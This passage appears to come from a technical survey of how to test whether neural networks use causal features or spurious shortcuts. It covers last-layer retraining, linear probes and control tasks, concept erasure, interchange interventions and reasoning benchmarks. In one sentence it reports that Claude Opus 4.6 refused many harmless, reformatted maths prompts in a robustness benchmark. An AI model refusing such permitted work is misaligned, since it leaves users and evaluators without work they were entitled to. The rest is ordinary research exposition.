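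Software can suggest cues to test. One version of Alavi's method compares images that are difficult for a classifier with images it classifies confidently, then uses a language model to turn the differences into hypotheses about the context. This widens the search, but only to differences that the captioning and language models can describe. No method can find every spurious cue from the training data alone because, as Alavi notes, two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature is stable.

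Even with a complete list of cues, the number of combinations grows quickly. UrbanCars, a benchmark with two types of car and two binary spurious cues (the background and a nearby object), has eight combinations. Ten binary cues and two labels would give 2,048, many with few or no natural images.

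## Does the network use the causal factor, or only contain it?

A classifier that follows the background when the cues conflict may still represent the animal's coat. Researchers have to study the network's internals to find out what it contains and which parts affect its predictions.

### Retraining only the last layer

Most image classifiers end in a linear layer, which multiplies each coordinate of the representation by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose this layer computes r₁ + 2r₂, and the classifier labels the image "coyote" if the total is positive. r₁ is 1 for a coyote's coat and −1 for a dog's, and r₂ is 1 for rocks and −1 for grass. A coyote on grass gets 1 − 2 = −1, so it is labeled "dog". The representation encodes the coat correctly, so setting the weight on r₂ to zero would fix the error.

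Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned this idea into a method:

1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the last layer.
3. Train a new linear layer on a small dataset in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks, each with a spurious cue. In Waterbirds, the cue is the background. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the cue is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the cue is words such as "never". In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether a comment is toxic, and the cue is mentions of groups such as Muslims.

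| Dataset | ERM | ERM, last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Retraining one layer did about as well as training the whole network with group DRO, so the encoders must already have contained much of the core feature.

Some encoders learned the causal factor even when the spurious cue always matched it in training. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network started from ImageNet weights, so it may have had good bird features before it was trained on Waterbirds.

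They also trained small networks on two-part images. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, which always matched the label in training, and the bottom half showed a harder core feature. When the halves conflicted, the networks always followed the top half, so their accuracy was 0%. A linear classifier trained on balanced data could still read the core feature from their representations with high accuracy when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it showed a photograph of a car or truck. When the top half matched the label in only 99% of training images, the classifier could read the core feature in all three cases.

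These results suggest that a specialised method may improve accuracy without learning a better representation. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared encoders trained with ERM and with several robust methods. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After they retrained both last layers on balanced data, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90% for group DRO. Across their datasets, no robust method kept an advantage of more than one or two points. Group DRO's gain thus came mostly from how its last layer weighted the features, not from a better representation of the birds. A causal method's gain could have the same source, which its developers could check by retraining the last layer of both their network and the baseline.

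Reweighting has limits. An ordinary ImageNet network classified by shape in only 21.4% of the images it classified by either shape or texture. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this share to 34%, while training a whole network on those altered images gave 81.4%.

### Earlier layers

A network may also lose a core feature before its last layer. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze existing networks and trained a separate linear classifier on the output of each layer. They first trained these classifiers on the original training data, in which the spurious correlation was intact. The best earlier layer gave higher worst-group accuracy than the final representation on Waterbirds (87.1% against 79.4%), CelebA (82.0% against 56.0%) and MultiCelebA, a harder version of CelebA (46.0% against 20.8%).

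A classifier on an earlier layer could do better than one on the final layer because the core feature may be missing from the final representation, or because it may be there but hard to find with biased training data. Giving both classifiers plenty of balanced data helps separate these explanations. On Waterbirds, the gap then almost vanished (94.0% against 93.9%), so the final representation did contain information about the bird. The earlier layer still led by 6.3 points on MultiCelebA and 16.8 on Colored MNIST, which suggests that the final layers had discarded something useful or made it unreadable to a linear classifier.

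Uselis and Oh suggest that the final layers memorise the rare exceptions in the training data. As evidence, they found that new images from rare groups lay unusually far from the training images of the same group in the final representation, but less so in earlier layers. They chose the best layer using validation data from the new distribution, so their method still needs some labelled examples from it. The advantage of earlier layers was also small or absent for vision transformers, a common alternative to convolutional networks. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, had also reported better worst-group accuracy when they retrained a classifier on features from all layers.

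A classifier can therefore fail even when its representation is adequate. If retraining the last layer on balanced data repairs the classifier, its encoder already held what the task needed. If retraining fails, the feature may still exist in an earlier layer or in a form that a linear layer can't use, or the balanced dataset may be too small. Even a successful repair shows only that the new classifier can use the feature, not that the old one did.

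### What a linear probe measures

A retrained last layer is a probe for the task label. Researchers can probe for any other factor they can label, such as whether a camera-trap photograph has dim or bright light:

1. Freeze the network and record the representation R of each photograph.
2. Label each photograph as dim or bright.
3. Fit P(dim | R) = σ(wᵀR + b), where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant and σ converts any number into a probability.
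4. Measure the accuracy on new photographs, and compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer.

High accuracy means that a flat boundary in the space of representations separates most of the dim photographs from the bright ones, but later layers may not respond to the light. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give a simple proof for a language model. They imagine adding a neuron with no outgoing connections whose value is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. A probe could read gender from this neuron perfectly, but the model's output wouldn't change for any sentence.

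### Control tasks

A flexible probe can score well by memorising. For example, a probe for parts of speech could learn that the vector for "walk" means "verb" without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this with a control task, in which each word gets one random part of speech and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

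If one probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, and another scores 96% and 70%, the second probe's score is better evidence about the representation. Its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 26 points, compared with 5 for the first. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. They also found that probes on a layer of ELMo, an early language model, were about as accurate as probes on a random representation but much more selective.

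Accuracy on a control task depends partly on how easily the representation lets a probe distinguish words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the language model had random weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the control task is unlike real language, because "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, and the best model for the control only memorises.

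A control test with random labels also can't detect when a probe reads a correlated factor. In the two-cue example, a probe for species can score 90% by reading only the background. The background doesn't predict the random labels, so the control score stays low and selectivity is high.

A better control preserves the correlation between the labels and the suspected shortcut but removes the labels' other correlations with the images. For the camera traps, researchers could shuffle the species labels among photographs with the same background. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn that rocky backgrounds usually go with coyotes, so only a higher score from a probe trained on the real labels would be evidence that the representation contains something more about the animal.

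*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this design to probes that predict success or failure from a language model's internal states. Success rates differed between positions in the text, so a probe could score well by inferring the position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the success labels within each position. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. Position therefore can't fully explain the result, but some other correlated factor could still contribute.

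### Causal graphs in TabPFN

TabPFN is a neural network that predicts one column of a table from the others, such as a patient's diagnosis from the rest of a medical record. Its developers trained it to do this on synthetic tables generated from structural causal models. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) tests whether its internal representations contain a table's causal graph, meaning which columns directly influence which others.

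The researchers froze TabPFN and trained a decoder on its representations. For every pair of columns, the decoder outputs the probability that the causal graph has an arrow from one to the other. They trained it for 100,000 steps, each using 32 synthetic datasets with known graphs, and tested it on 500 more datasets with 5 to 20 columns. The decoder ranked true arrows above false ones nearly as well as AVICI, a network trained specifically to discover causal graphs, and better than several statistical methods. Its precision fell as the number of columns grew.

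Decoding the graph worked best from the middle layers, 4 to 6 of 12. Decoding was less accurate when the researchers gave TabPFN random weights, bypassed its main layers, or trained it to predict badly. The original training therefore made the graph easier to decode.

But the decoder had 3.6 million trainable parameters and learned from the correct graphs. The researchers also marked which table entries came from interventions, so the input already contained much of the evidence about causal direction. TabPFN may have only put this evidence into a convenient form, with the decoder inferring the graph from it. The study found that the decoder's design mattered about as much as the encoder.

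Nothing in the experiment shows that TabPFN uses the graph to predict, and it may not need to. If two Gaussian variables X and Y have a linear relation, the models X → Y and Y → X can fit the same data equally well, and the best prediction of Y from X is the same under both. The version that predicted badly also had worse causal decoding, which fits the idea that the graph helps prediction, but the extra training could have damaged both separately. One could test whether TabPFN uses the graph by altering the part of the representation that encodes an arrow and checking whether the predictions change accordingly.

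### Erasing a factor

Concept erasure is one such test. If a probe reads the background along a direction w of length one, researchers can replace each representation R with

R′ = R − (wᵀR)w.

Every R′ has a value of zero along w. The researchers then run the remaining layers on R′ and measure how much the answers change, as in amnesic probing.

If two factors' directions overlap, erasing one also weakens the other, so a change in the classifier's answers may not show which factor it uses. For example, if the coat's direction is at 45° to the background's, erasing the background's direction also shortens the coat signal by 29%. The classifier could then get worse even if it uses only the coat. Researchers should therefore check that probes for other factors still work after the erasure, and compare the classifier's drop in accuracy with the drop from erasing random directions.

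An erasure that leaves the classifier's output unchanged can also mislead. Suppose two coordinates both record the background, and the classifier uses only the second. If the probe reads the first, erasing that coordinate will have no effect, and the background will wrongly seem unused. Training a new probe after the erasure would reveal the second copy. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that removing a single direction does not test whether the network needs the information. Good control scores don't solve this problem. On one task, the paper's probes were at least 99.97% accurate and controls with shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of chance, but those figures measure only what a probe can read.

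### Swapping a component between two inputs

Erasure shows whether a network depends on some information. An interchange intervention can test a more specific hypothesis about what that information does. Researchers use activation patching to copy one component's value from the network's run on a source input into its run on a base input. They then compare the network's output with the output that a proposed algorithm would give after the same swap.

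Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the theory with a tiny network that receives two pairs of symbols. It has to tell whether the pairs have the same relation, meaning that both match or neither does. If every input is 0 or 1, a simplified version needs only four hidden units, with ReLU(n) = max(0, n):

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

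y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) + ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂).

An output of 0 means "same relation" and 1 means "different relations". The proposed algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then checks the right pair, then compares the two results. The hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together store the result for the left pair.

| Run | Inputs x₁ to x₄ | Hidden units h₁ to h₄ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
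| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Base, with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

In the base input, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't. In the source, the left pair doesn't match. If the algorithm combines the source's result for the left pair with the base's result for the right, it has two non-matching pairs, so its output is "same relation". The network's output after the swap is 0, which agrees with the algorithm. Both original outputs were 1, so the swap can't have worked by copying the source's output.

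One swap could agree with the algorithm by luck, so researchers try many and report the share that agree, called interchange-intervention accuracy. Swapping h₁ and h₂ together agrees in all 256 combinations of base and source here, while swapping h₁ alone agrees in only 168 (66%). The result for the left pair is therefore stored in the two units together.

If all such swaps, for every variable in the algorithm, have the same effect in the algorithm and the network, then the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler causal model that matches the network under these interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops this idea into a general framework for explaining neural networks.

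Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own set of units. In encoder B, which blends coat and light, copying either coordinate would change both factors. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map φ to the representation R, swap part of φ(R), and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search adjusts φ until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues note that, in a network trained on the pair-matching task, earlier researchers found no match using whole units, but a rotation was enough to find one.

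### Can any algorithm be aligned with any network?

A learned map might itself supply the structure that researchers attribute to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map φ can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different internal states, that each layer has at least one state that leads to each possible output, and that the layers have enough units to hold the algorithm's variables. If every input has its own internal state, φ can work like a lookup table, arranged so that each swap produces a state that leads to the desired output.

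Their experiments went further than the theorem. With a nonlinear map, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on a task they couldn't do, which was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Small networks with random weights also exceeded 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on the pair-matching task. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence about a network if the map is very flexible.

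One reply is to test the map on inputs of a different kind from those used to fit it. In the same study, maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were new. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, and accept that such a map shows a minimal form of implementation, since it lets researchers control the network's output. But they argue that an algorithm explains a network only if it helps predict what the network will do in new cases. If a network has learned to compare two pairs, the same internal component should work for shapes, faces and arrows.

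They also set three conditions for saying that a component represents a property: the component must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the component must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, when a classifier mistakes a dog for a coyote because of the dog's coat, the supposed coat component should have the value it usually has for coyotes. A map that only looks up the right answer for each familiar input would have trouble meeting the last condition.

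Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 2025 experiments, accuracy with linear maps roughly followed the language model's performance as it learned the task, whereas the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly throughout. But the later work on parasite features shows that linear maps can mislead too.

Suppose a language model's internal state has two coordinates, g and n. The model ignores g, which is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. It uses n to choose the next verb's number, singular if n is below 0 and plural if n is above 0. Both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" have n = −0.5, so the model correctly continues with "is". If we rotate the coordinates by 45° and replace the man's value of u = (g + n)/√2 with the woman's, leaving the other rotated coordinate alone, the man's state moves from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5) and the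 verb becomes "are". The swap itself created this link between gender and the verb's number, so the change in the verb doesn't show that the model normally uses gender to choose it.

Sutter and colleagues found such connections in real language models, using a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates. In one case, they studied the carried 1 in addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which could already solve sums like 27 + 64. Swapping a learned component could change the model's answer to that sum from 91 to 81, the result of leaving out the carried 1. But when they erased the two-dimensional subspace containing the component, accuracy was still 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points, after erasing random subspaces. Given the small extra drop, the subspace may have played a minor role, and other parts of the network might have compensated for its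 loss, but the model clearly did not depend on it for most sums.

Combining swaps with erasure is therefore safer than using either alone. The 2026 study also plotted the model's output across the learned subspace. For the carried 1, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, where the model does need the feature, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their answers.

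Researchers still disagree about how much such swaps prove. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a swap can create the illusion that the network uses a factor by combining a direction that does not affect the output with one that can but is normally dormant. Wu and colleagues replied that a real feature can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a swap along those directions is not necessarily misleading.

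### Causes of the output and causes in the world

Even a flawless swap shows only what causes the network's output. Suppose changing a classifier's background component from "rocks" to "grass" changes the answer from "coyote" to "dog". The component is then a cause of the answer, even though the background is not a cause of the animal's species.

A component that affects the output need not match any single factor in the world. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) distinguish the factors that generated the data from the concepts researchers define on a representation, and do not assume that the two coincide. They also study which changes to a representation preserve the meaning of an intervention.

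Their example of a failure involves two binary coordinates, which could be coat c and light l. A different representation contains the same information but stores l and c ⊕ l, which is 1 if c and l differ and 0 if they don't. Setting the coat to 0 without changing the light now requires setting c ⊕ l equal to l, so no single value of that coordinate means "coat 0".

Zaghw and colleagues prove that this problem cannot arise if the change only rearranges information within separate blocks of coordinates or moves coordinates to new positions. This holds as long as researchers track which coordinates belong to each block and intervene on whole blocks. For example, if a method recovers the coat as a block of three coordinates, setting all three has a stable meaning, but setting only one may not. Any change that mixes blocks breaks this guarantee for at least one set of concepts. Identifiability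 therefore matters for interpreting interventions as well as for reading factors from a representation.

Researchers can connect a component with a factor in the world by intervening on both. Suppose editing the coat in photographs, and nothing else, changes a classifier's answer in 40% of cases. The researchers then repeat the edits while holding the component thought to represent the coat at its value from the original photograph. If the answer now changes in only 10% of cases, most of the coat's effect passes through that component. If it still changes in 40%, the classifier responds to the coat by some other route, even if a probe can accurately read the coat from the component.

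## What does a gain on a reasoning task show?

Many researchers regard reasoning tasks as stronger evidence than classification because some questions seem impossible to answer without knowing a mechanism. Suppose a video shows a blue car speeding up and hitting a van, and the question is whether they would have crashed if the car had stayed at a constant speed. The video doesn't show what would have happened in that case. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) describes this problem using potential outcomes. Let T be 0 if a question describes what really happened and 1 if it changes the premise, let Z be the rest of the question, and let Y(T) be the correct answer. Ordinary training data come from P(Y | T = 0, Z), so they include Y(0) but never Y(1).

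The argument is weaker when the training data include changed premises along with their answers, as in many reasoning benchmarks. A model can then learn what such answers usually look like. If question writers mostly ask about things that mattered, "no, the crash would not have happened" might be right 80% of the time, and a model could score 80% by always giving that answer and ignoring the video. A model could also learn that correct options tend to be longer, or that a crumpled bonnet in the last frame means a collision.

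### Visual puzzles

*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste et al., 2019) used puzzles like those in IQ tests. Each has a three-by-three grid of simple pictures with the last one missing, and six possible answers. One to three factors, such as colour or shape, stay constant within each row. If the first row is all red, the second all blue, and the two pictures in the third are green, the missing picture must be green.

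The researchers trained 360 encoders without labels, using six variants of the VAE, six settings of each, five random seeds and two sets of images. They then trained ten reasoning networks on each encoder's representations, 3,600 in all. Every training batch contained newly generated puzzles, so the networks could not succeed by memorising.

The design also blocks a less obvious shortcut, which is to find the answer by comparing the six options without looking at the grid. The researchers made each wrong answer by changing one of the constant factors in the correct picture and drawing new values for the factors that were free to vary. If shape, size and colour are all constant within rows, the correct picture will usually be the one with the most common shape, size and colour among the options. The reasoning network cannot use this pattern because it scores each option separately, alongside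 the grid.

For the first 20,000 training steps, encoders with higher disentanglement scores tended to support more accurate reasoning. The rank correlation was high for two scores that measure how a representation responds when one factor is fixed and the rest vary. It was fairly weak for two others, which measure how much better the best coordinate predicts each factor than the second best does. By 100,000 steps, average accuracy had reached about 80% on one set of images and 90% on the other. No score correlated strongly with accuracy by then, and the encoder's reconstruction error had become a better predictor. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment with different encoders and also found a benefit only when there were few training examples.

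This pattern makes sense if a flexible network can learn to undo a blend but needs extra examples. Comparing only final scores would have hidden most of the benefit of separate factors. The encoders differed in other ways too, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that separation sped up learning. However, networks given the true factors also did well after only a few steps, which supports the idea that it did. The result concerns the format of the representation rather than causal relations, since solving the puzzles requires finding which factors stay constant, without needing to know how one factor affects another.

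### Questions about traffic videos

*SUTD-TrafficQA* (2021) introduced about 10,000 traffic videos with more than 62,000 multiple-choice questions. Some questions are about what is in the scene, while others are about what will happen next, what caused an accident, how someone could have avoided it, or what would have happened under a different condition. The paper limited how often the same answer was correct within each type of question, and it tested for shortcuts with models that never saw the video. A network that read only the question scored 25.21%, and one that also read the options scored 26.65%, against 25% for guessing. The wording therefore helped little in finding the answer, at least for small networks of that period.

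Cues in the video are harder to rule out. Another baseline evaluated each frame separately and averaged the results, and it scored 30.45% even though it had no information about the order of events.

Chen, Shen and colleagues used this dataset to evaluate *CaRiNG* (2024), a causal method for scenes in which a single frame does not show everything, as when a bus hides a car. Its encoder estimates the hidden variables at each moment from several frames, and a decoder reconstructs the current frame from them. A penalty encourages the hidden variables to be independent of one another given their past values. In a simulation with three true factors and two measurements, CaRiNG had an MCC of 0.93. TDRL, an earlier causal method whose encoder lacks the extra frames, had 0.63. A sequential VAE, which has the temporal context but not the independence penalty, had 0.75.

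For the traffic questions, the researchers built both CaRiNG and TDRL on HCRN, an existing video question-answering network. They also compared both methods with CMCIR, a method from *Cross-Modal Causal Relational Reasoning for Event-Level Visual Question Answering* (2022).

| Method | Accuracy on traffic questions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.00% |
| Frames judged separately | 30.45% |
| HCRN | 36.26% |
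| TDRL | 37.32% |
| CMCIR | 38.58% |
| CaRiNG | 41.22% |
| People | 95.43% |

The experiment had several useful controls. CaRiNG and HCRN use the same module to match video with text, and CaRiNG has only about 3% more parameters (43.7 million against 42.3 million). CMCIR used more powerful pretrained video features than CaRiNG, so the features can't explain CaRiNG's lead over CMCIR. The gain is also unlikely to be an accident of which questions were in the test. CaRiNG leads HCRN by 4.96 points, and with 6,075 test questions, the standard error of that difference is about 0.9 points if the questions are independent.

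But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the causal part of the method. TDRL also has a causal model of the hidden variables, yet it beat HCRN by only 1.06 points. CaRiNG beat TDRL by another 3.90 points, but its encoder has more temporal context, which could help a video model whether or not it recovers any causal factors. A run with the same frames and decoder but no independence penalty would have separated the two explanations. The researchers ran a comparison like this in simulation, but not on the traffic questions. They also didn't report how much the traffic results varied across random seeds. Each training epoch took about twice as long for CaRiNG as for HCRN.

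They did vary the number of past time steps in the model of the hidden variables. Accuracy was 41.22% with one step, 41.23% with two and 41.27% with three. They interpret this as robustness, but we would also expect similar accuracies if that part of the model contributed little.

A breakdown by question type would help, because a method that captures traffic dynamics should gain most on questions that depend on them. The CMCIR paper reports that its method beat HCRN by 5.30 points on counterfactual questions and 4.98 on questions about avoiding accidents, but by only 1.93 on basic understanding. The CaRiNG paper reports only overall accuracy.

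Since nobody knows the true factors in the traffic videos, CaRiNG uses the training loss as a substitute measure of identifiability. This loss combines reconstruction error with the independence penalty, and it was lower for CaRiNG than for TDRL. CaRiNG concludes that better identifiability was the main reason for the gain. The lower loss is weak evidence for this, because an encoder that sees more frames can reconstruct a scene better even if its coordinates blend the factors. CausalVerse, a later paper by Chen and colleagues with the same lead author, gives a warning about downstream gains that also applies here.

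### Changing the wording or the rules

Researchers often test language models by altering a problem in ways that shouldn't affect the reasoning. Suppose a problem asks how many photographs a ranger collected, given 12 on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday, three of them blurred. Changing the ranger's name or replacing 12 with 14 doesn't change the method. The answer to the original problem is 36, because blurred photographs still count. A model that answers 33 may have learned that every number in a school problem gets used.

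Language models from before 2025 often failed such tests. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites 2024 studies in which reordering the premises reduced accuracy by over 30% and adding one clause reduced it by up to 65%. In the paper's own tests of several kinds of change on 100 problems from the same source, distracting context caused a collapse only in GPT-4o mini, not in newer models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

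Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made stranger changes to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. They reversed the words, wrote the text in a zigzag or interleaved two problems, and told the model how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly kept their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, which reveals little about its reasoning. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

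That loss doesn't show that the open-weight models had only memorised the problems. The models also had to decode the text, and Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it reached the length limit. In a separate test, the researchers gave models several ordinary problems in a row and scored only the last. The open-weight models did worse as the sequence grew, even though the problems kept their original wording. Long contexts can therefore reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

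Stronger models are not always more robust. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added simulated typing errors to prompts. GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy on clean prompts with and without its thinking mode, but with thinking on, the errors lowered its accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on average, the largest drop of any frontier system in the study.

Computer programs allow a more direct test, because the code is the mechanism and anyone can run it on a new input. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted the outputs of short programs with 99.12% accuracy, but its robustness measure showed a significant fall (−19.52) when the researchers altered the tests. Gemini 3 Pro's measure was slightly positive, but when the altered input made a program fail, it named the correct error only 48.56% of the time. A near-perfect score on the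 original programs thus did not reveal a large difference between two leading models.

Other tests change the rules themselves. For example, 27 + 64 is 91 in ordinary arithmetic but 102 in base 9. A model that has only learned common sums will tend to answer 91 to both, while one that can apply the carrying rule should be able to adapt it. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tested image generators with 198 prompts based on 33 rules, such as gravity pulling to the left or upward. Most scored poorly under the changed rules. Generators that did better on the normal versions of the rules often did better on the changed ones too, so part of the failure may come from a general difficulty in following rules.

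*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six language models on working out the long-term consequences of changed premises. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but none of the models was close to perfect. They did better on scientific and technical scenarios, which often have more stable mechanisms. Success on this kind of test is better evidence that a model has learned a mechanism than success on reworded problems, because a familiar answer will usually be wrong once the premise has changed. The evidence still isn't conclusive, since the training data may contain similar scenarios.

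### Shared shortcuts in question answering

Another approach is to test a model on questions from a different source. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined this approach for models trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset of questions that are answered by selecting words from a passage. They ranked the models by their accuracy on five other datasets, then by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words that also appear in the question.

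To measure a model's reliance on a shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't. If a model scores 90% on the first group and 72% on the second, its relative drop in accuracy is 20%. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings order every pair of models the same way and −1 if they order every pair the opposite way. They also trained a new model on each dataset and measured its reliance on the same shortcuts.

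| Dataset | τ between accuracy and low shortcut reliance | Shortcut reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (training source) | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

SearchQA and NaturalQuestions were worse indicators of shortcut reliance than new questions from SQuAD itself. Even a dataset with a high τ can be unreliable for choosing the single best model. NewsQA has a τ of 0.75, but choosing the top model by its score on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean choosing one with 23% more shortcut reliance.

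The last column helps explain why. Models trained on the other datasets also learned SQuAD's shortcuts, so those shortcuts must work there too, and a model that relies on one could keep its advantage on a supposedly independent test. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on TriviaQA learn the shortcuts strongly, yet accuracy on TriviaQA is still the best guide to shortcut reliance. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions distorts the rankings. The study compared few models and covered only shortcuts that earlier researchers had found, so the exact correlations may not hold for current language models.

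### Adapting a model of orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed testing what a model assumes when it learns something new. They call their method an inductive-bias probe, though it differs from the probes described earlier because it adapts the whole model instead of reading a frozen representation. A proposed world model φ assigns a state to each input, such as the board position after a sequence of moves. The researchers invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state, adapt the model to each, and examine its predictions m(x) on new inputs. With a finite number of states and yes-or-no answers, they measure two things:

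- Respecting state: P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)), which is high if inputs in the same state get the same prediction.
- Distinguishing state: 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)), which is high if inputs in different states often get different predictions.

A model needs to do well at both respecting state and distinguishing between states, since one that always gives the same answer respects state perfectly without distinguishing any states. Using many tasks follows the same logic as the theorems that link competence at many goals to knowledge of the environment.

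Kepler could predict a planet's position by fitting an ellipse to its path, and Newton later explained the path with a law of force. In their main example, which recalls this history, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then adapted it to 100 small datasets whose answers were linear functions of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The adapted model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

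They also adapted the model to predict the force on a planet, then searched for a formula that fit its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², but the search found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model given the true state.

The results were similar for the board game Othello. The transformer's preferred move was legal about 90% of the time, but learning to predict moves did not improve its score for respecting state (0.70, against 0.71 for an untrained network) and lowered its score for distinguishing states (0.62, against 0.84). Models adapted to reconstruct the board often produced an incorrect board with the correct legal moves. They had apparently learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict moves.

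One objection to the orbit test is that no model could infer a planet's mass from its path, because the mass hardly affects the path when the sun is far heavier. Vafa and colleagues addressed this by training another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses and giving it some answers from each test orbit. It still did badly, and the formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

A more serious objection is that the failure came from how the model received positions. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol. The model had to learn that neighbouring bins were close together, and it did so only partly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the symbols' vectors with an R² of 0.86. A model with a distorted representation of space can't easily compute the distances that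 Newton's law depends on.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions so that the models learned to tolerate errors. They then varied how many past positions a model could see.

| Past positions | R² for force | R² for the ellipse's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The original failure therefore doesn't show that transformers can't learn forces from orbits. But limiting the model to two positions builds in part of the answer. For short time steps,

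next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A model given only two positions must compute something equivalent to the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass, to predict accurately. A probe could then read the acceleration from any layer that holds the two positions and the prediction. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the adaptation test, so it is unclear whether their Newtonian model would use forces in new tasks. Intervening on its activations could test whether it uses forces even to predict orbits.

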